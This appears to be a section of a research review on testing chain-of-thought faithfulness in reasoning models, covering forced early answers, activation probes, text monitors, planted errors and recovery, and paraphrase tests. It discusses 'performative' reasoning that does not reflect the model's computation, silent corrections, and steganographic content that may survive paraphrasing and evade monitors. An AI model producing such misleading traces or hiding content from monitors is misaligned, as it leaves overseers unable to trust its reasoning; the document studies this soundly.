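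These numbers come from a heavily filtered set of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace where the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining traces, the model never had the right answer at the start, so there had to be a boundary somewhere. The filter must also have removed nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer. The numbers therefore show where the answer settles when reasoning succeeds, but they don't measure how often the model needed to reason.

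For traces that pass the filter, the results are good evidence that the text before the boundary produced the answer, because the model fails without that text and gives its final answer with it. This is the production claim from the last section, and it is hard to establish any other way for an unedited trace.

Datta and colleagues kept the cases where the answer never changes. On Qwen3-4B, averaged over all their datasets, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The answer never changed in about half of the multiple-choice questions, and it almost never changed when the model chose a tool from a fixed list. Harder mathematics problems would give a higher figure.

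The two results therefore don't conflict, even though Scalena and colleagues find a sharp transition in nearly every trace and Datta and colleagues find no change in two thirds of queries. The filter Scalena and colleagues used would have removed nearly all of the no-switch cases in the other paper. Cases with the right answer from the start fail its first condition, and cases with a wrong answer throughout would almost always fail its second.

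Both papers record one answer per cut, which can hide a shift in probability that is too small to change the most likely answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked at the distribution instead. They wanted to know when a model settles on refusing or complying with a request. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces from each of four open models, cut each trace at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every prefix. If $q$ is the share of the eight that refuse, their measure of disagreement is the average of

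$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would give 0.875 on average with eight responses. All four models scored below 0.2 after only 20% of the trace.

This measure compares only responses from the same prefix, so a trace with eight refusals at the 20% cut and eight compliances at the end would score zero both times. A second test by Ri and colleagues is more direct. They found the places where a trace turned from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse, and sampled 100 responses before and after each turn. About 74% of the turns came when at least 95% of responses were already on one side. They also compared each model with thinking on and off, and the majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, so the prompt alone was enough to settle the outcome for most requests.

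### Corrupting the text on either side of the boundary

If the text after the boundary has no effect, altering it should not change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. They randomly selected a fixed share of the numbers, raised or lowered each by 1 to 5, and then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the full trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they removed everything after the boundary and altered numbers in the remaining text. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

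| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary, rest removed (%) | Altered after the boundary, full trace kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The left column is further evidence that the early text produced the answer. Truncation alone can't rule out that the model benefited only from having more tokens to compute over, regardless of their content. Altering the numbers changes the content while keeping the length about the same, and at 50% nearly three quarters of the answers changed.

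The comparison between the columns is harder to interpret. The model can still copy from an intact derivation when the damage comes after the boundary, but it has no intact text when the damage comes before, because the researchers removed the rest. A third condition, with a damaged first part and an intact remainder, would show how much of the gap is due to this difference. The remainder often restates the result, so including it would probably restore some of the correct answers.

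Altering half the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers, even though that text was supposed to have no effect. The pens trace suggests how this could happen. If we delete step 4, the model still answers 12. If we change step 4 to "Check: 14 / 2 = 7 groups", the think block contains a 12 in step 3 and a 14 immediately before the reply, and the model may well copy the 14. The model doesn't need step 4 to reach its answer, but changing that step can still affect the answer. As with whole traces, removing text and replacing it are different tests, and here they give different results on the same part of the trace.

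Another possibility is that so many wrong numbers confused the model. Scalena and colleagues counted any change of answer, so their result doesn't distinguish between confusion and copying an altered number.

They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The corruption test contradicts that description if we take it literally. The truncation results support the weaker claim that a forced answer doesn't need this text. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they allow that the later text may adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up turns.

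### Forced answers, activations and the visible text

An answer can be available to a model long before a reader could find it in the trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this gap on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, where most questions need several steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

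- **Forced answer.** For DeepSeek-R1, they closed the think block and opened a data field named "answer", so that the next token would be a letter. They then read the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- **Activation probe.** They trained a small classifier to predict the final answer from the model's internal states up to that point.
- **Text monitor.** They gave the partial trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the answer the trace was heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

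On MMLU, the forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor became comparably accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table gives the difference between each method's slope and the monitor's. A value near zero means that the answer became available to the model at about the same rate as it became visible in the text.

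| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't show this. By their measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is performative on MMLU but hardly at all on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose GPQA-Diamond figures are about half its MMLU figures.

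The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. The prompt tells it not to solve the question, to treat discussion of the options as neutral, and to prefer returning "N/A" to guessing too early. A monitor more willing to guess would narrow the gap and make the same traces look less performative. The instructions were the same for both benchmarks, though, so they can't easily explain the difference between the two.

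A model could make up a forced answer on the spot because the cue requires a letter. This is less likely if the probe finds the same answer in the model's internal states during an uninterrupted trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds causal evidence. It uses a probe to decode answers that were fixed before the reasoning began, then pushes the model's internal states along the direction the probe found. This shifts the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

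Forced answers and probes sometimes disagree, which shows a weakness of forcing. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the two smallest, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe was well ahead of the forced answers. The researchers suspect this is because forcing adds an abrupt ending that small models would not have produced at that point. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, when they should have been converging on the final answer. The researchers suggest that these forced answers may rely too heavily on whatever the model is working through at the cut, giving a plausible answer instead of the one the model believes. Under either explanation, the model may already have settled on its final answer even when the forced answer differs from it.

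### Control cuts

A result from one cut is hard to interpret without comparing it to cuts elsewhere in the same trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such controls. The researchers estimated the model's commitment at each step by tracking the probability of the correct answer with a logit lens, which converts internal states into probabilities for the next token. They called a step "confabulated" if this probability disagreed with what the trace had stated so far and the step hardly changed the probability. They used this term because, in the typical case, the model seems to have its answer already and continues deliberating in writing.

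Each of 2,088 traces was cut at a confabulated step, and the model was forced to answer. As controls, the same trace was also cut one or two steps away and at a random step. Comparing cuts within the same trace removes the effect of differences in question difficulty.

Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher after the cut at the confabulated step than after the random cut, and Li and colleagues conclude that these steps are unnecessary. The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because they chose the confabulated step where the probability of the correct answer was highest, while a random cut often falls before the model has worked out an answer. The cut at a neighbouring step is the fairer control, and the difference from that control was 2.8 points.

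Even that advantage comes from the easier tasks. It was 8.0 points on a logical deduction benchmark and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but was not detectable on GPQA-Diamond or MATH-500. On PrOntoQA, a benchmark of formal deduction chains, cutting at the confabulated step did worse by 4.5 points, though this could be chance. This pattern resembles the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between recall and multi-step questions.

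A more basic limitation is that the experiment compares the three cuts only with each other, not with the full trace. This can show which cuts are better places to stop, but finding out whether the remaining text mattered would require comparing each cut with letting the model finish.

In another test, Li and colleagues kept the rest of the trace but replaced the confabulated step with the same number of tokens from a different problem's trace, then forced an answer at the end. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step in the same way. They infer that the model ignores the confabulated steps as it processes the trace. The evidence is thin, since replacing a random step also lowered accuracy very little. When a long trace contains its result several times, almost any one step can be replaced and the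 model can still get the answer from another part of the trace.

This result differs from that of the number test, where altering the later text changed up to 28% of answers, but the edits also differed. Li and colleagues replaced a single step with text about another problem, which offers no plausible alternative answer. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers throughout the later text and kept it on topic, so the model read a slightly wrong version of its own calculation.

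### Whether the rest was for show

When the answer settles early, many of these papers conclude that the rest of the trace was for show. Datta and colleagues describe the later tokens as potential "post-decision explanation", and Boppana and colleagues put "theater" in their title. The conclusion doesn't follow from an early answer, because the later tokens could be checking that answer, and a check that passes leaves it unchanged.

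In the pens trace, the forced answer is 12 both before and after step 4, so step 4 is idle by the tests above. But step 4 is a check, and it could have changed the answer if there had been an error to find. If the model had written 14 in step 3, dividing 14 by 2 would have given 7 groups, which contradicts the 6 groups in step 1, and the model could have gone back and corrected the sum. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the check was for show.

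The way researchers locate the boundary makes this problem worse. When a check finds an error, the forced answer changes, so the last switch falls at that check or later. Any checks after the last switch therefore left the answer unchanged, and the finding that they had no effect on it follows almost by definition. The same is true when Li and colleagues report that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, since they selected those steps for hardly changing the model's commitment.

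Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words like "wait", "but" and "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it. They rightly conclude that such words are a poor sign of whether the model is still updating its answer. We would also expect similar frequencies from a model that checks its work throughout and finds errors only in some places.

Boppana and colleagues describe a trace in which a late check succeeds. The question asks what a print statement outputs in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer, and by the time it had gone through the options, the probe estimated its confidence at 90%. At step 38 it considered how the two versions differ and changed its answer. Someone who had stopped the trace shortly before then would have found the model confident and might have judged the remaining reasoning unnecessary.

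Another of their traces looks much more performative. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, although the probe already predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence. The model then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. This does not show that these passes could not have changed the answer. Showing that would require inserting an error before the check and letting the model continue, which is the subject of the next section. If the model passes over obvious errors and still writes "correct", its checks are performative.

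Some evidence links expressions of doubt to real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout 215 of 522 MMLU traces. In those traces, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization at 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. But within a single trace, the link between a particular moment of doubt and a shift in the probe's confidence varied with the model, the benchmark and the window size.

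### What the model could say and what it would go on to say

A forced early answer is the answer a model gives when someone makes it stop reasoning, and it might differ from the one the model would have given had it continued. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their cue as a soft intervention that pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

The researchers call a forced answer a mid-guess if the model is confident in it but it isn't the final answer. On MATH-500, 1,789 of the 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces in their length analysis (41%) contained at least one mid-guess. An auditor who stopped at the first confident answer would therefore have recorded an answer other than the final one in about two traces out of five. Researchers need the full trace to call an answer settled, because they have to check that nothing later overturned it.

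Early stopping has the same problem. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the boundary while the model was still writing. On MATH-500, stopping as soon as the probe fired saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five consecutive signals saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, where confident wrong guesses are common, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of the tokens. The *VERS* experiment described earlier showed a similar loss of accuracy on a smaller model, even though it required four consecutive trial answers to agree.

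In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo reports a small example of an early leaning that did not last. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and nearly every rollout recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, to read Qwen3-8B's leaning just before it gave its recommendation. In five of the six rollouts tested that correctly recommended driving, the oracle still read the leaning as "walk". Six rollouts are too few to support much, and the oracle was so sensitive to the wording of its question that some versions failed even when the answer was in the text it was reading.

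Measuring what a model would go on to say requires leaving the think block open and sampling many continuations from the same prefix. The sentences that matter by this measure can differ from those found by forcing an early answer, as the section on resampling shows.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model relies on a prefix because the prefix yields the final answer. Such a prefix is sufficient for the answer, but the model may not be relying on it, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that only perturbing the trace can settle this. The clearest example is the no-change cases of Datta and colleagues, where every prefix, including the empty one, gives the model's final answer, right or wrong. The flat curve therefore doesn't show whether the trace played any part.

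### Early answering as a measure of faithfulness

Lanham and colleagues proposed early answering as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithful reasoning, and others have since used it to score faithfulness. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested how well early answering and six other metrics measure faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava needed explanations whose faithfulness they already knew, so they made pairs of altered models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model represents Rihanna as a researcher and the other represents her as a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, and they measured how often each metric did so, compared with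 the 50% expected from guessing.

They ran this on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four tasks that included counting objects and combining facts. All seven metrics often failed to beat the random baseline. Metrics that measured changes in probability did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed, which is a reason to plot confidence as well as agreement when forcing early answers.

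This counts against using an early-answering score to measure whether a trace describes the model's computation. It has less bearing on the experiments in this section, because the models were not reasoning models and the main tests used short explanations constructed by the researchers, which left little to cut. Truncation is also badly suited to the task. Both explanations support the answer "no", and the altered model would say "no" without either of them, so cutting them short does almost nothing to distinguish them. Early answering can show when an answer becomes available and, on questions the model can't answer without reasoning, that the trace was needed, but it can't show which of two explanations for the same answer is true.

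## Inserting a mistake and watching for recovery

To find out whether a model's checks can catch an error, a researcher can plant one. She replaces step 1 of the pens trace with "18 pens make 5 groups", removes everything after it, leaves the think block open and lets the model continue. The model can respond in four ways:

| Response | How the trace might continue | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the mistake | "5 groups at £2 each is £10." | 10 |
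| Corrects it openly | "Wait, 18 / 3 is 6, not 5. So 6 × 2 = 12." | 12 |
| Corrects it silently | "Each group costs £2, and 6 × 2 = 12." | 12 |
| Never uses it | "One pen costs two thirds of a pound, and 18 × 2/3 = 12." | 12 |

Recovery means reaching the original answer despite an inserted mistake, so the last three responses all count. An auditor who records only the answer sees 12 each time and can't tell whether the model repaired the mistake or ignored the trace. The 2023 version of this test has the same weakness, because Lanham and colleagues scored each task by how often the answer changed.

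The continuation is more informative than the final answer. If the model writes "Wait, 18 / 3 is 6" and still answers 12, it must have used the inserted text, because the edit changed the rest of the trace.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated open recoveries from silent ones by hand. They changed one number in correct worked solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and checked that each change would have led to a wrong answer if the model had followed it. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4 the larger error produced more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, but in the other two models most of the additional recoveries were silent. GPT-4 recovered most often from a miscopied number, which it could look up earlier in the text, and least often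 from a miscalculated number that appeared twice. So the recovery rate depends a good deal on which mistake the researcher inserts.

Yee and colleagues call silent recoveries unfaithful because the written argument no longer supports the answer. That is a fair criticism of the trace as an explanation, but a model that silently corrects a step has still processed that step.

### Seven edits to nine reasoning models

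In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger test on real think blocks. They collected 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine of their open models had solved. They cut each model's own trace at the paragraph break nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, applied one of seven edits there, and sampled eight continuations from the same model, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations.

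Two of the edits are meant to be harmless: one correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the trace up to the cut. Two add noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three are meant to mislead: a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, wrote the edits that had to fit the context.

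Their main measure is majority robustness, which counts a case as robust if at least five of the eight continuations are correct. This is lenient, because an edit that leads to wrong answers in three of the eight doesn't lower the score. Their appendix also gives a mean score for each model, edit and position. Some of these means aren't multiples of 1/600, so they can't be shares of the 600 problems. They appear to be averages over single continuations, which are more useful here. The table shows the mathematics scores for four of the models, first for edits at 10% of the trace and then at 90%.

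| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (%) | EXAONE-Deep-32B (%) | QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 85.1, 96.2 | 99.0, 99.8 | 99.6, 99.8 | 99.4, 98.9 |
| Paraphrase | 79.1, 94.5 | 81.3, 96.9 | 99.5, 99.7 | 99.1, 99.1 |
| Random characters | 80.2, 92.8 | 98.8, 99.6 | 99.6, 99.8 | 98.5, 97.8 |
| Wikipedia text | 73.0, 83.1 | 98.0, 99.1 | 93.2, 95.7 | 84.7, 76.5 |
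| Wrong step | 81.6, 93.3 | 98.8, 99.7 | 99.3, 99.7 | 99.4, 98.7 |
| False fact | 82.9, 93.7 | 99.0, 99.7 | 99.3, 99.8 | 99.6, 98.3 |
| Unrelated opening | 82.5, 87.4 | 91.8, 98.8 | 48.7, 80.4 | 96.6, 87.7 |

The correct step is the best control for the wrong one because the same outside model wrote both. On mathematics, the wrong step lowered the scores of all nine models by at most 4 points compared with the correct step, and the difference was under one point for most of them.

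However, some of the steps meant to be wrong may have been correct. In the paper's example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. The inserted step, that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, is therefore true. If Qwen2.5 often wrote a correct step when asked for a wrong one, the recovery rates for this edit are too high. But the false fact inserted in the same example is actually false, and the recovery rates for that edit are about as high.

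Early edits usually did more damage than late ones, except in QwQ-32B, where Wikipedia text and unrelated openings did more damage towards the end of the trace. Larger models generally recovered more often, but EXAONE-Deep-32B reached the right answer in fewer than half of its continuations after an early unrelated opening, far less often than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

Von Recum and colleagues also repeated the wrong step up to five times on the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between repetitions. Accuracy fell from 63% to 46% for the smallest model, but only from 99.8% to 99.1% for QwQ-32B. In another test, they had a different model finish an edited trace. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of the traces that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model was robust on 67% of those that QwQ-32B had begun. Recovery depended far more on the model that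 finished the trace than on the one that began it.

The choice of problems favours recovery. Even the smallest model had solved every problem, so a 32-billion-parameter model probably found most of them easy and could often have worked out the answer again from the question. This makes it harder to tell whether the model repaired the trace or didn't use it. Choosing problems the models could already solve makes wrong answers more likely to come from the edit, but the resulting recovery rates don't apply to problems at the edge of a model's ability.

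### Where recovery fails

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got nearly the opposite result with some of the same models. They planted text at the start of the think block in DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and left the block open. The questions came from five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The planted text was one of four kinds:

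- Rambling with no information about the problem.
- A trace that solves an unrelated question.
- A trace that solves a slightly altered version of the question.
- A trace that solves the right question but reaches a wrong answer.

All four kinds lowered accuracy. In the worst case, the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

The amount of planted text probably explains much of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one wrong step into the model's own, otherwise correct work, whereas Yang and colleagues inserted complete incorrect traces, in which everything in the think block supports a wrong final answer. The questions also differ. Yang and colleagues generated the incorrect traces with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they could use these traces only for questions that the small model got wrong at least once in five attempts. This excludes many of the easy questions on which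 recovery is most likely.

The results of the two experiments agree more closely when the edits are similar. When Yang and colleagues kept only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, larger models recovered less often than smaller ones, and the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The EXAONE Deep family showed the same trend, which is consistent with EXAONE-Deep-32B's low score in the table above.

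A model can fail to recover from planted text even when it is able to recognize the problem. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed the models the same planted texts and asked whether each one was helpful. The larger models identified the unrelated texts almost perfectly, yet they continued the same kind of text when it was in their own think block.

Models without reasoning training recover less well, even from a single error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, with one equation changed to a wrong result. The small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, and the loss shrank sharply with size. The models completed these partial solutions outside any think block, so the results provide little evidence about traces. But they suggest that the high recovery rates of small reasoning models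 are partly due to training.

### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after an edit. To measure this, they had a language model label whether each of the next 20 sentences cast doubt on the reasoning so far. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped after every edit except the paraphrase and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share of doubting sentences was slightly higher in continuations that ended in the right answer, and the researchers conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery.

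A model can express doubt without having found an error. After a correct inserted step, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. It may have been reacting to unfamiliar wording, a problem discussed in a later section.

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short unrelated opening. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only checked its work on the unrelated question and never noticed that it was solving the wrong problem. In 30 successes, it noticed the switch inside the think block 16 times, reasoned its way back to the original question in the answer stage 9 times, and was right by chance 5 times.

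A more direct test is to add an expression of doubt to the trace. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues wrote "Wait" after each edit and let the model continue. For edits at 10% of the trace, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, but by only about one point after a wrong step or a false fact. Most models had little room to improve in the latter two cases, so the test can't show much about those cases. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again", which raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 (on a 0-to-1 scale) for incorrect traces and for full-length traces about an altered question. The models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. Telling them in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

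*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar split in four models without reasoning training. Inserted expressions of uncertainty moved the models away from wrong paths, but the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. Doubt seems to make a model more likely to correct an error, provided it is able to.

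### What recovery costs

A model that reaches the right answer after an edit may have written much more than it did originally. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each edited trace, excluding the inserted text, with that of the original. The table gives the average change in length over the five positions.

| Model | Correct step (%) | Wrong step (%) | Wikipedia text (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
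|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14 | +32 | +665 | −37 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | +9 | +124 | −60 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5 | +20 | +57 | −61 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9 | +18 | +158 | +238 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1 | +10 | +54 | −62 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | +404 | +390 | +625 | +331 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5 | +14 | +159 | −35 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6 | +9 | +53 | −22 |
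| QwQ-32B | +8 | +16 | +167 | −44 |

Wikipedia text lengthened traces by more than 200% on average at every position, although two models account for much of the increase. The median model's traces grew by 158%.

The length of the text after a wrong step helps show whether a model repaired the mistake or ignored it. If the models had ignored it, they should have written about as much as they did after a correct step. Eight of the nine wrote more, by 3 to 18 percentage points of the original length. Some of this extra text may come from continuations that followed the mistake for a while before turning back, but those models used the mistake too. Phi-4-reasoning-plus shows why the correct step is needed as a control. Its traces grew to about five times their original length after a wrong step, but they grew as much after a correct one, so the growth alone is not evidence of repair.

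### Paraphrase without a change of meaning

Von Recum and colleagues found that the most damaging edit for several models was paraphrasing the first tenth of the trace, which added no error. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 81.3% after the paraphrase, compared with 99.0% after a correct inserted step, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 77.9%, compared with 93.3%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B were unaffected. In a check of 100 paraphrases per subject, GPT-5.1 rated 92 to 98% as equivalent to the originals, so lost content can't explain drops this large.

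The researchers blame the loss of doubt. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, as did only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. But QwQ-32B lost no accuracy even though its traces became 44% shorter, and adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase recovered only 3 points on the logic problems.

The paraphrase may also have moved the models out of their usual way of reasoning. In the paper's example, a trace that begins "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and includes a "Hmm" becomes "To solve this problem, I need to find". That sounds like the start of a finished solution in an ordinary chat reply, and a model that continues in that style will write a short solution with few checks. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the loss of doubt, because the paraphrase changed the style and removed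 the doubt at the same time.

The 2023 paraphrasing test treats a fall in accuracy as a sign of hidden information, but on current models the change of style is enough to explain the fall. Steady accuracy is also weaker evidence that nothing is hidden than it seems. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing by a language model can't reliably remove every kind of encoded content. It criticizes a method in which researchers train one copy of a base model on the original traces and another on paraphrased ones, then compare their performance. If the code survives the paraphrase, both copies learn it and perform about equally well.

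### Repairs after the think block closes

Models sometimes correct an inserted mistake in the final answer without correcting it in the trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began the think block with an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6", let the model finish, and compared the conclusion of the trace with the final answer. In one example, R1-Distill-32B carried the error through its trace to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct answer, $18.

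| Model and problems | Repaired inside the trace (%) | Wrong trace, right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three R1-Distill models, GSM8K | under 6 | 55–78 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 42.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 81.9 | 10.8 |

The R1-Distill models might have reached their answers by ignoring their traces and solving the problems again from the question. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, so that the model had only the corrupted trace, and it still produced right answers. It could do so because an inserted error like "3 + 4 = 6" contains everything needed to correct it. Correcting "18 pens make 5 groups" would require the size of a group, which appears only in the question. The control shows that the models can repair an error from the trace alone, though they may do something else when they can see the question. The pattern also held on new problems that the models could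 not have memorized.

Phan and colleagues found that the models' internal states also differed between answers that recovered after a corrupted trace and answers that did not. Pushing the states along a direction derived from the recoveries made the models better at finding mistakes, and pushing the other way made them worse.

This kind of repair is rare in traces that nobody has edited. On the same problems without the planted error, a wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also looked for mistakes that models had made and silently corrected, and found them only where the model had probably seen the problem in training. A model can often easily spot a planted error that it would not have made itself, but it has already failed to notice its own errors. High recovery from planted errors is therefore poor evidence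 of how often a model corrects its own.

### Taking away the room for repair

Models need to write more text to recover from a mistake, so they recover less often when they have little room to write. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started Qwen3-4B's solution to each of 100 MATH-500 problems with one flawed step. The model solved 20% of them. Phan and colleagues tested a model with the same name on problems from the same benchmark, and it solved about 93%. But Amjith and colleagues used weights without instruction tuning and capped outputs at 1,024 tokens in training, and even their trained models solved only 41% of the problems without a planted flaw. Recovery was 24% after training on flawed openings and 19% after ordinary training, a difference that could be chance with 100 problems.

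A researcher can prevent the model from writing a correction by closing the think block right after "18 pens make 5 groups" and forcing an answer. She then compares the forced answers with those from continuations in which the block stayed open. Suppose 94 of 100 open continuations end in 12, but 70 of 100 forced answers are 10. The model evidently uses the false step when it can't write any more, so it probably corrected the mistake in many of the 94. If 90 of the forced answers were 12 instead, the model would most likely be working from the question, although it might also be correcting the step internally.

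Scalena and colleagues' number test, described earlier, is close to the forced-answer condition in this comparison. In that test, gpt-oss-20b usually no longer gave its original answer when half the early numbers were wrong. The models von Recum and colleagues tested nearly always recovered from a wrong step when they could keep writing. The two studies differ too much in their models and in the amount of damage to attribute the whole gap to being able to keep writing. Running both conditions on the same edited traces would show how much of the gap this explains.

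If the model gives 10 when forced to answer, that would be evidence that the inserted mistake influenced its answer, but not that the original step 1 produced the original answer of 12. An answer of 10 would be better evidence of influence than an arbitrary wrong answer such as 11, because five groups at £2 each would cost £10.

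## Edits that imply a particular new answer

The altered step "18 pens make 5 groups" implies an answer of 10. An auditor who knows this in advance can count how often the answer changes at all and how often it changes to the one the edit implies, which is called a flip to target.

The two counts differ because an edit can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't use the edit's content. The new text may be clumsy or contradict a nearby sentence, or the resampled continuation may happen to go differently. A model disturbed in this way might answer 9, 11 or 24, but it is unlikely to answer 10. Suppose 40 of 100 edited rollouts no longer end in 12. If 36 of those end in 10, the model almost certainly used the false count in the sum. If the 40 answers are scattered over a dozen values, the edit disrupted the model, but we can't tell whether the model used the number 5.

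A second edit makes the case stronger. "18 pens make 7 groups" implies an answer of 14, so answers of 14 should replace answers of 10. If the answers follow both edits, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran an early version of this test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model without reasoning training. They fine-tuned it to do long multiplication step by step, then replaced one intermediate number with a random one. In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so it writes 1 and carries 2. The next is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. They changed the carry from 2 to 4, which makes the second result 67 and changes the tens digit of the answer from 5 to 7. The model gave 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry implies.

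The largest group of failures came from shortcuts, usually where one of the numbers was 0 or 1. When the model multiplied by 1, it copied the other number and never used the written carry that the researchers had altered.

### How often a model hits the target by chance

In long multiplication, a random error almost never matches a five-digit target. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a disturbed model that picks at random among the three wrong letters matches the target a third of the time.

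We can correct for this. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts whose answer changes at all, $t$ the share that reach the target, and $m$ the number of options. If disturbed answers spread evenly over the $m-1$ other options, the share $f$ that follow the edit satisfies

$$t=f+\frac{c-f}{m-1}$$

If a question has four options, and 60% of answers change and 50% land on the target, then $f$, the share of answers that follow the edit, is 45%. The other 15% that change are assumed to spread evenly over the three remaining letters, so a third of them hit the target by chance. This assumption fails when the target is already the most likely wrong answer.

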